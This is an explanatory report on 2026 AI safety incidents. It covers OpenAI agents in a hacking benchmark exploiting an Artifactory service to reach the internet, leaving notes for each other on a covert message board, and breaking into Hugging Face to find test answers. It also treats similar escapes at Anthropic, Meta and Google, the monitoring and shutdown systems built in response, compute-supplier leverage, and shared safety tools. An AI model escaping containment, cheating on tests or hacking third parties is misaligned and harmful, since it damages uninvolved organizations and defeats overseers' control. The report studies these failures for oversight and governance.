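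The models worked as agents, which can run programs and pursue a task over many steps. Each agent had a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a package service made by the company JFrog. OpenAI hosted its own copy, which could fetch packages from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. The weak point was therefore a shared, internet-connected service more than a misconfigured setting.

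The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some agents guessed that Hugging Face might host solutions. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and then found flaws in the company's own systems. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran code on 41 of its production dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

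The break-in did not raise the agents' scores. Most of them had already got the answer by cheating, but wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading software would also check how they got it. A few agents wrote in their reasoning that the hacking was unethical and did not take part, while others noted that it was probably unauthorized and continued anyway.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for each other. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

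A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that staff traced it to the ExploitGym test and the message board but decided they didn't need to stop the test. On July 4, the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline the next day and found that the agents had gained administrator access. It reported a flaw to JFrog on July 6 and restarted the tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet on July 8.

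Responders knew about the message board in June, but the leaders in charge of the July 5 response did not know about it or understand why it mattered. They closed the routes they had found and restarted a test whose agents were still looking for others. If this information didn't get from one OpenAI team to another within eight days, it was even less likely to reach an outside company.

OpenAI had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that its improved version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

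### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network, where agents were still breaking into systems. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone else's account on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Its investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on July 21.

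Hugging Face therefore waited nine days after the first break-in to hear from OpenAI who was responsible. Almost all of that delay came before OpenAI suspected anything. Once OpenAI had evidence, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. The two companies might have made the connection sooner if they had compared technical records on July 17, though it isn't clear when Hugging Face noticed the server name.

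The agents had also used accounts belonging to people who had no part in the test. By July 28, OpenAI had identified four such accounts on four services in the Hugging Face incident, and a few more in other tests. It said it would keep notifying the services' owners directly.

OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, examined the models' behavior and published their own report. OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face, which had done its own investigation with open-source models, to its trusted access program, which lets security teams use OpenAI's stronger hacking models.

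### The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that Anthropic's agents had hacked three organizations.

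The connection was already open, so these models did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic still judged their behavior misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. The four cases exclude the one in which Mythos 5 acted on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organization's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the test (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during tests (The Indian Express, 2026).

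The misconfigurations at Anthropic and Meta's tester are in one way more worrying than OpenAI's case. OpenAI's agents had to exploit previously unknown software flaws to get out, which takes skill and leaves traces that a monitor may catch. A much weaker model can get out through a wrong network setting, and its traffic looks normal to any system that treats the connection as allowed.

### Incidents that took longer to come out

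OpenAI kept finding more cases. In one, from June, an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. TechSpot reported that OpenAI told the authorities only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records.

Other agents used developer keys they had found online to get data from the US Census Bureau. According to Fortune (2026), evidence emerged in early September that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. The research organization Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into the US Education Department's civil rights website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no sign that the agents had succeeded.

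On September 20, an OpenAI research model got out again, this time from a restricted training environment. It used a gap in the network filtering to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

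The harm was small, but the delay matters because OpenAI had adopted a rule in August for its most serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. An alert about a model reaching the internet from a restricted environment seems to fall under this rule. If it did, OpenAI exceeded the limit by about two hours.

### The steps a protocol would need

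OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is documented well enough to set out as a sequence:

| Step | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI's decisive alert concerned its own network | OpenAI's alert came six days after the intrusion ended |
| Stop | OpenAI began stopping the tests, then blocked the benchmark completely | July 19–20 |
| Preserve records | OpenAI kept the agents' files from the outside account and locked away the models' weights | From July 20 |
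| Notify the affected company | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face | July 20 |
| Notify others | OpenAI reported flaws to JFrog and contacted the owners of other services | From July 6 |
| Publish | OpenAI issued a first notice, then a full technical report | July 21 and August 26 |

Some of these steps conflict. The agents had left files in a public account, and OpenAI had to copy them as evidence before removing them. Deleting them immediately would have destroyed the credentials that led OpenAI to Hugging Face.

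Stopping the tests also took longer than the table suggests. By July 23, staff had reported that every job using that family of research models was shut down, but on July 29, OpenAI found another version still in use.

In its account of its initial response, OpenAI doesn't mention telling any government authority or the cloud company whose services the agents had entered, though it may have told both.

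The other cases suggest different priorities. At Anthropic and at Meta's testing company, somebody should have checked the network connection before the test began and been ready to cut it. The main problem in the Australian case was late notice. Authorities heard about it about three months later, by which time ordinary server logs may have expired. The September escape took a long time to stop, even though the alert came quickly.

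### Where responsibility was unclear

In the test that Meta's contractor misconfigured, Meta had built the model and the contractor controlled the network. The contractor's mistake explains how the model got online, but not why it then hacked a third party's system. Each company also had only part of the evidence. The contractor would have the network logs, while Meta was better placed to examine the model's internal activity, unless it had given the contractor the weights. A testing contract therefore needs to specify who watches the model during the test, who can stop it and who notifies the victim. The same questions apply to government testers, including the UK institute.

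The Modal case was even more complicated because it involved one of the company's customers. Modal is a cloud platform for AI, and the customer had left a test application open to the internet. OpenAI's agents took control of the application and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its own platform and the isolation between customers had not been compromised. OpenAI knew what its agents had done but had no contract with the customer. Modal did have that relationship, although it had not caused the problem. In practice the host has to pass on the warning, but nothing in OpenAI's published plan obliges either company to make sure the customer gets it.

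JFrog wrote the flawed software, but OpenAI chose to host it inside a hacking test. Hugging Face's users were not at fault for the break-in, though the credentials they had left exposed made it easier.

OpenAI has since asked governments, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, to require developers, companies that run models for others, companies that deploy them, and users to secure the systems they control. This rule is sensible, and would have required Meta's contractor to fix the network setting. It works less well for Hugging Face, which did control its systems and was attacked by a model that OpenAI had failed to contain.

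### What OpenAI changed between August and November

On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The changes OpenAI made that month responded to both Astra and the Hugging Face incident.

For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold. After the September escape, it paused again, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

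OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several stages. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have the 30 minutes described above to show that the alarm is false.

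The second half hour is probably the more important change, because the new rule requires staff to have a reason to let a test continue. On June 27, they let the test run because they saw no reason to stop it.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, though it says the figure varies a lot between jobs. That is a substantial amount for a company short of chips. An outside testing firm might not be able to run the same checks at all, because the first stage looks inside the model and so requires access to more than the model's answers.

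OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet, which is a good reason to repeat such tests after each repair.

The offline rule doesn't cover every stage of a model's development and use. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI divides this process into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Once employees start using a model for their normal work, it can reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and its internal chat. OpenAI then relies more on the model's training, on classifiers and on monitoring than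 on isolation.

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that tracks research jobs and can stop them. When a monitor or staff member decides to end a job, Control Room receives the job's ID. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not. The maximum delay is 35 seconds, which 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes to stored copies of earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the jobs it controls lose permission by default.

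The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order. In September, such a system could have removed most of the two and a half hours between a person seeing the alert and the job ending. It would have made no difference on June 27, when staff decided against stopping. It also stops only the model's output, so someone would still have had to find and remove the administrator accounts and programs that agents had left on other machines in July.

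Together, the targets allow at most about an hour between the system detecting serious misconduct and the job ending. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents spent about three days on the internet before they got into Hugging Face, but more capable agents may take less time.

### Whether the new rules reach rented computers

OpenAI rents much of its computing power, so its safeguards protect less if they cover only its own equipment. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's sandboxes ran in the cloud, and on July 19 the agents gained administrator control of a cluster on a managed cloud service and reached a cloud-hosted store of passwords and keys.

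OpenAI applies its rules by type of work, regardless of who owns the machines. OpenAI's *Control Room* refers to "every research inference workload" across its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18. 日本時事新聞 lists a network and cloud boundary that cuts whole clusters off from the internet among the barriers for the research stage. A research job on computers rented from Microsoft or Oracle should therefore fall under the same rules as one on OpenAI's own. The halt would also work there, since it takes effect in the software that runs the model and requires no action from the building's owner.

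The owner's duties are less clear. OpenAI's August announcement, which introduced the monitoring targets, does not mention Microsoft, Oracle or any other compute provider. A provider can notice odd network traffic or new connections in a customer's account, and can cut the network or the power if the developer's controls fail. To do this well, it would need to know whom to call at OpenAI and when it may act without permission.

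Control Room also covers only research. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate means of taking down its public services. The OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock presumably fall outside the 35-second limit too, since customers run them on other companies' platforms.

### OpenAI's incident response plan and its partners

OpenAI had a written plan before the incidents became public. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, summarizes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and a separate plan covers cybersecurity incidents.

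Under the AI plan, OpenAI may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether it counts as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify the relevant internal teams. Response teams then contain the problem, find its cause and extent, and work on a lasting fix. Finally, OpenAI considers whether the law requires a report or whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". California and the EU set deadlines for legally required reports.

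That last phrase is the closest the plan comes to covering partners. OpenAI does not promise to notify a cloud host, a testing contractor or a company harmed by its model, and it sets no deadline for doing so. In the framework's security section, OpenAI promises access controls and inspections for buildings that host unreleased weights, but it does not specify who inspects buildings it does not own.

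The framework also fits the July incident poorly. It mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal ones only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. It defines severe harm by examples such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The break-in was serious for Hugging Face but presumably did far less harm than that. The framework also lists sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections among OpenAI's protections, but agents were already getting past them in the month it was published.

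In its August technical report, OpenAI said it was adding a protocol for misaligned models to the plan. The protocol will define which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a job or approve its restart. Getting around another company's security controls will be one of the triggers. Someone will also be responsible for coordinating notice to affected parties "where appropriate".

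By November, OpenAI also had a policy on publishing incidents. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI investigates every safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. This should make it harder to leave a case like the German wiki unmentioned. But if an agent has entered a company's systems, that company needs to know well before the public does, while it can still change its passwords and save its logs. OpenAI has published no deadline for notifying affected companies.

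## What a compute supplier can demand of a developer: Microsoft with OpenAI, SpaceX with Anthropic

OpenAI's published plans give its compute suppliers almost no role in handling an incident. Suppliers still have power over a developer, because it can't train models or serve customers without chips. Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint board to review models before release. SpaceX rents data center capacity to Anthropic and has no known say over what Anthropic releases, but it can end the contracts.

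### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI have worked together since 2019, and OpenAI developed its leading models on Microsoft's Azure computers. In a 2023 paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, before any law required one.

The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and the board had to review any model that crossed one before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which presumably includes building it into a product such as Bing. Staff documented the model's risks and how they had measured and reduced them, including results from adversarial testing and, where appropriate, from outside evaluators. The board reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran its own review of each product, since a product can have filters and limits that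 the underlying model lacks.

In this description, Microsoft did not name the board's members. It also did not explain how they reached a decision, what happened if the two companies disagreed, or what one company could do if the other skipped the review.

### The test in India

Microsoft skipped the board's advance review at least once. In late 2022, months before GPT-4's release, Microsoft tested an early version of the model on Bing users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It said the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

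The New Yorker revisited the episode in an April 2026 investigation based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

Microsoft had a working copy of the model and a search engine to put it in, so nothing technical stopped it from going ahead. OpenAI could not easily punish Microsoft, which supplied its computers and much of its money. The board therefore depended on both companies choosing to wait for its decisions.

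OpenAI's leaders were sometimes unclear about what the joint board had approved. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. Altman later told a colleague that, according to OpenAI's lawyers, GPT-4 Turbo did not need the joint board's review. OpenAI's top lawyer did not recall giving that advice.

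### What the agreements since October 2025 cover

On October 28, 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement as part of OpenAI's restructuring. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to be OpenAI's compute provider, which reduced its control over OpenAI's supply of chips.

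The announcement did not mention the Deployment Safety Board. It included a few terms related to safety, but they mostly settle who owns what:

- If OpenAI declares that it has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an independent panel of experts has to verify the claim. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research depend on the result.
- Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement did not define the guardrails.
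- OpenAI may release model weights publicly if the model meets certain capability criteria, which the companies did not publish.

The panel is the closest of these to a shared safety body, but it would decide whether a model counts as AGI, not whether it is safe to release. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has the power to stop a release on safety grounds, under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. No announced term gives Microsoft a vote on that committee.

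The companies loosened their ties again in April 2026, when Microsoft's license became non-exclusive and OpenAI gained the right to sell its products on any cloud. The announced changes concerned licensing, revenue and distribution. A review shared only with Microsoft would make less sense now that AWS also sells OpenAI's models.

It is unclear whether the board still exists. In November 2026, OpenAI described the controls it applies to a model from research through internal use to public release, and it presented them as steps it carries out itself. The companies may have dissolved the board or let it lapse, or they may still use it for models that go into Microsoft's products.

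### The terms between SpaceX and Anthropic

SpaceX became a major compute provider after it bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. In May it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and it later added capacity at Colossus 2. Three months before the May agreement, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had called Anthropic "evil". According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic was severely short of computing power, while Musk wanted revenue from idle chips before SpaceX listed its shares and a chance to annoy OpenAI's Sam Altman.

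Neither company has published the contracts, but both had to describe them to investors when they listed their shares. The terms changed several times:

| Filing | Monthly payment | Total | When either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, May 20 | $1.25 billion | Nearly $45 billion through May 2029 | On 90 days' notice |
| SpaceX, June | $1.25 billion | About the same | On 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
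| Anthropic, September draft | Not reported | Up to $84.5 billion | On 90 days' notice |
| Anthropic, October 26 | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after periods ending in January and March 2027 |

The May total comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (Malik, 2026) reported the three-month initial term that SpaceX added on June 1. The September figure comes from a draft that Reuters saw, according to *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

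The October terms now apply. They cover at least two agreements, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026). One agreement's non-cancelable period ends in January 2027, so the earliest it could end is between about April 1 and May 1, depending on the exact day. The other's ends in March, so the earliest it could end is between about May 30 and June 29. Anthropic expects the full capacity in December 2026. The figure was still $120.5 billion when Anthropic's shares began trading in November, but it is a maximum that the companies can reduce or cancel, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

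SpaceX wanted the short notice period. When US securities regulators asked in May why it had not filed the contracts, it answered that its business did not depend on them. It wrote that either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences" and that other customers would easily take the capacity because advanced chips were scarce. Musk publicly promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" but said he wanted to be able to take the chips back if computing power became very tight, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

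### Musk's claim about harm to humanity

On the day of the announcement in May, Musk also wrote that SpaceX had kept the right to take its chips back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the press release contained no such term and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

The published terms do not support the claim. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted the passage on Anthropic from SpaceX's May filing. The passage covers the capacity, price, end date and 90-day notice, but does not mention safety or harm. Anthropic's October description includes the same kind of exit, with later dates. The unpublished contracts could still contain a safety clause. But a right to take back the chips at any time would be a significant risk for Anthropic's investors, so its lawyers would probably have wanted to disclose it.

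SpaceX's ordinary right to leave requires no reason, so Anthropic has nothing to dispute. However, SpaceX must wait until the permitted date and then another 90 days. A right to leave for safety reasons could let SpaceX act at once, even during the non-cancelable period, but SpaceX would have to show that the harm had occurred and that Claude had caused it. Anthropic could challenge that in court or ask for time to fix the problem.

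Musk named no one to judge the harm, so in practice he would probably do it himself. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), he is the company's chief executive and chairman and controls the outcome of shareholder votes. He appears to have assessed Anthropic informally. In posts that Willison quotes, Musk said he had spent a lot of time with senior staff to learn how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, that he was impressed, and that no one had set off his "evil detector". NDTV argued that he could cut off Anthropic's computing power if Claude became too "woke" for his taste. The phrase "harm humanity" is vague enough to allow that reading, though a court might not accept it.

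From early 2027, Musk will be able to end SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic on 90 days' notice without explaining why, whether he has decided that Claude is dangerous or wants a higher price. SpaceX will therefore hardly need a safety clause except in an emergency.

### What losing the capacity would do to Anthropic

Anthropic has not published SpaceX's share of its computing power, but its spending gives a rough idea. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $5.0 billion of the company's compute came under short-term commitments with suppliers Anthropic did not name. SpaceX received about the same amount that quarter from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

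If these are the same payments, SpaceX received about half of what Anthropic spent on computing. Anthropic says short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable long-term compute, so SpaceX's share of the capacity would have been smaller.

SpaceX's share of Anthropic's spending may stay near half for a while. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year. It has committed to spend $70 billion on computing power and infrastructure over 12 months, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026), although that total may not count the months that either side can still cancel. Over the longer term, SpaceX's share is much smaller, because its $120.5 billion is about 13% of the roughly $900 billion that Anthropic has agreed to spend in total.

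If SpaceX withdrew its computing capacity, Claude's subscribers would probably notice first. Anthropic planned to use that capacity mainly to answer their requests, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Anthropic could respond by lowering usage limits, raising prices, or moving chips from research to serving customers. None of these would necessarily make Claude safer, because Anthropic would still have the weights and could run the same models on other companies' machines.

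Anthropic has several other suppliers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, listed the commitments in its draft filing: $111 billion with Google Cloud, $110 billion with AWS, $31 billion with Microsoft and more than $160 billion for Google-designed chips from Broadcom, among others. Anthropic already runs Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, so it would not have to start from scratch to move work between them.

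SpaceX could leave in the spring of 2027, before much of Anthropic's replacement capacity is ready. The Broadcom deal covers about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity, due between 2027 and 2031, according to the investment site InterCapital. For comparison, Anthropic described Colossus 1 as more than 300 megawatts. Another $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments is subject to conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, or to termination rights, and Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of it after September 2027. SpaceX's power over Anthropic should be greatest in the spring of 2027 and shrink as the other data centers open.

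SpaceX would also lose a lot, since the customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. SpaceX might find Colossus 1 hard to use for Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX rented it out after struggling with delays in its connection to other sites more than 10 miles away, an aging network and a mix of chip generations. SpaceX would more likely rent the chips to someone else, as it told regulators it could.

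### How Microsoft enforced its terms against an Israeli military unit

A compute provider that wants to act on a safety concern first has to find out what its customer is doing. Microsoft faced this problem in 2025, though with a defense ministry rather than an AI developer, because it had promised not to read the ministry's data.

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. In May, Microsoft had published a review that found no evidence that the military had broken Microsoft's terms or used the company's technology to harm people. Microsoft acknowledged at the time that it could not see how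 customers used its software on their own servers.

After the new report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees on September 25 that the investigators had looked at Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not at the ministry's stored content. The records supported parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled specific subscriptions, including some storage and AI services, but kept providing the ministry with cybersecurity services.

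A cloud company can therefore enforce a rule without reading the customer's data, if it knows what to look for. Billing records can show that a ministry rents an unusual amount of storage in one country, and emails can show what its staff asked Microsoft's engineers to build. But Microsoft's first review missed the problem, and the company needed journalists to tell it where to look. Suspending particular services did less unintended harm than ending the whole relationship would have.

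The suspension came seven weeks after the article. By then, the Guardian reported, the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands, and the newspaper's sources said the unit planned to transfer it to AWS. Microsoft could not stop the surveillance beyond keeping its own services out of it.

SpaceX would have a harder job with Anthropic. It can measure the power the chips use and the traffic leaving the building, but it couldn't tell from either whether Claude was helping someone build a weapon. SpaceX would probably learn of the harm from a victim, a journalist or Anthropic itself. It would then have to work out whether the model had run on its chips, since Anthropic runs Claude on several suppliers' chips.

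### Whether this power protects the public

Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that compute providers are well placed to check on developers, because training and running large models takes so many chips. A supplier can also act when no law applies. If a developer ignored clear evidence that its model was causing serious harm, a supplier's threat to withdraw much of its computing capacity might get its directors' attention faster than a lawsuit. Musk presented SpaceX's deal with Anthropic in a similar way, promising compute to AI companies "taking the right steps" for humanity, on the same fair terms SpaceX offers competitors when it launches their satellites.

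The threat could also work even if SpaceX never carries it out. As long as its largest short-term supplier can leave on 90 days' notice, Anthropic has a financial reason to avoid a public safety failure, whatever the supplier's motives.

The objections are stronger. SpaceX sells Grok, which competes with Claude, so it would gain from judging Claude harmful. Its own safety record gives little reason to trust its judgment. In FAR.AI's July test, Grok 4.5's safeguards were much easier to break than Fable 5's. SpaceX also has a financial reason to threaten to leave. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if data center capacity became scarce, SpaceX could cancel and offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the price. Musk replied that Anthropic can cancel too, and that SpaceX would lose revenue if computing became cheap and plentiful, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议*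 (2026).

Withdrawing chips also does not target the harmful model, because Anthropic would decide what to stop running and could cut something less profitable instead. Safety work might even suffer, since monitoring takes a lot of computing power and customers are less likely to notice its absence than a lower usage limit. In an emergency, 90 days is far too long. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, the model was offline within hours.

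As disclosed, SpaceX's right to leave is a commercial power that might occasionally serve the public. The Deployment Safety Board was better designed for safety, because it examined a particular model before release and both companies took part, but it had no way to stop a company that went ahead anyway. SpaceX can credibly threaten to leave but has no process for deciding when to do so.

A contract could combine the two. It could list the events that trigger a review, such as a model escaping its developer's control, and name an independent assessor who must answer within days. The supplier's first remedy would be to stop that model on its own machines, as Microsoft stopped particular subscriptions, and it could withdraw the rest of the capacity only if the developer refused to cooperate. Such a clause would restrain SpaceX only if the companies also limited its ordinary right to end the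 contract, because otherwise it could give notice even after the assessor cleared Claude.

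## Sharing safety tools and threat information between competitors

Contract terms and threats to withdraw chips work only between companies that do business with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly compete, but an attacker who finds a jailbreak for one company's model can try it on the other's the same day. A company without a supplier contract can still spread its safety practices by releasing tools for others to run or by agreeing to exchange information.

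### Tools that partners can run themselves

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety classifier whose weights anyone can download for free. Most classifiers learn a fixed set of rules in training, but this one takes a policy from the user along with the text to be checked, then gives a verdict and its reasoning. A bank could write a rule against requests for other people's account details and later change it without retraining the model.

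The chat service Discord was among the early testers. The smaller version runs on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, while the larger needs one 80-gigabyte data center chip, which rents for a few dollars an hour. Heavy traffic requires more chips because the model reasons about every item. OpenAI limits this cost in its own products by using small, fast classifiers to select what a reasoning model should examine.

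OpenAI tested the classifier against several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model judged every policy correctly. The larger version did this 46% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-5. The test was strict, but a partner should not rely on this tool alone. OpenAI warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples of one problem can still do better.

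Anthropic's Petri, also released in October 2025, tests how a model behaves. A researcher describes a situation, such as an employee discovering fraud, in ordinary language. An AI model called the auditor then plays the user and invents the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. A third model reads the conversation and scores it for deception, flattery and other problems, so people can read the worst cases first. The UK's AI Security Institute used an early version. The software is free, but the user pays for the output of all three models.

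When Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 scenarios, some models attempted to report "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as a company putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspected that they were responding more to the story's pattern than to actual harm. If so, their behavior in a staged scene may not predict their behavior in real use. A model may also behave better because it notices that it is being tested. In January 2026, Anthropic added a check that makes the auditor's scenes more realistic, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

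Microsoft developed PhotoDNA in 2009 with Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, to find known images of child sexual abuse. It turns an image into a string of numbers that changes little when someone resizes or lightly edits the picture. A company compares those numbers with a database built from confirmed abuse images, such as the one kept by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Many online services use PhotoDNA. Microsoft provides it free to qualifying organizations, so their main expense is connecting it and handling the matches.

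Farid has put the rate of false alarms at about one in 50 billion. But researchers showed in 2023 that an attacker could alter an image to avoid a match, or make a harmless image match. PhotoDNA also cannot recognize images that aren't in the database, so it misses almost anything an AI model has just generated. It is more useful for checking user uploads and training data. In 2023, researchers at Stanford used it to help find more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators.

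### Why a released tool creates no duty

An open license lets people use a tool with few conditions. A company that downloads gpt-oss-safeguard can loosen the policy, check only a tenth of its traffic or switch the classifier off, and OpenAI would not know. Anthropic has much more control over the classifiers that come with Fable 5.1, because it decides which companies may offer the model.

US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they become aware of, but not to search for it. The law therefore doesn't require companies to use a detection tool such as PhotoDNA, and a company that never runs it may have less to report than one that does. A developer or legislature has to add a separate requirement to make the tool compulsory.

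Released safety tools help most when a partner wants to act responsibly but lacks the money or staff, and they do little when a partner finds safeguards inconvenient.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

Some safety material is too dangerous to release, because a collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers as much as defenders. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks in November, runs a private channel for such material. All its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

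- flaws in models and safeguards, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats, such as who is trying to steal or tamper with a model, and how
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build biological weapons or acting without human control

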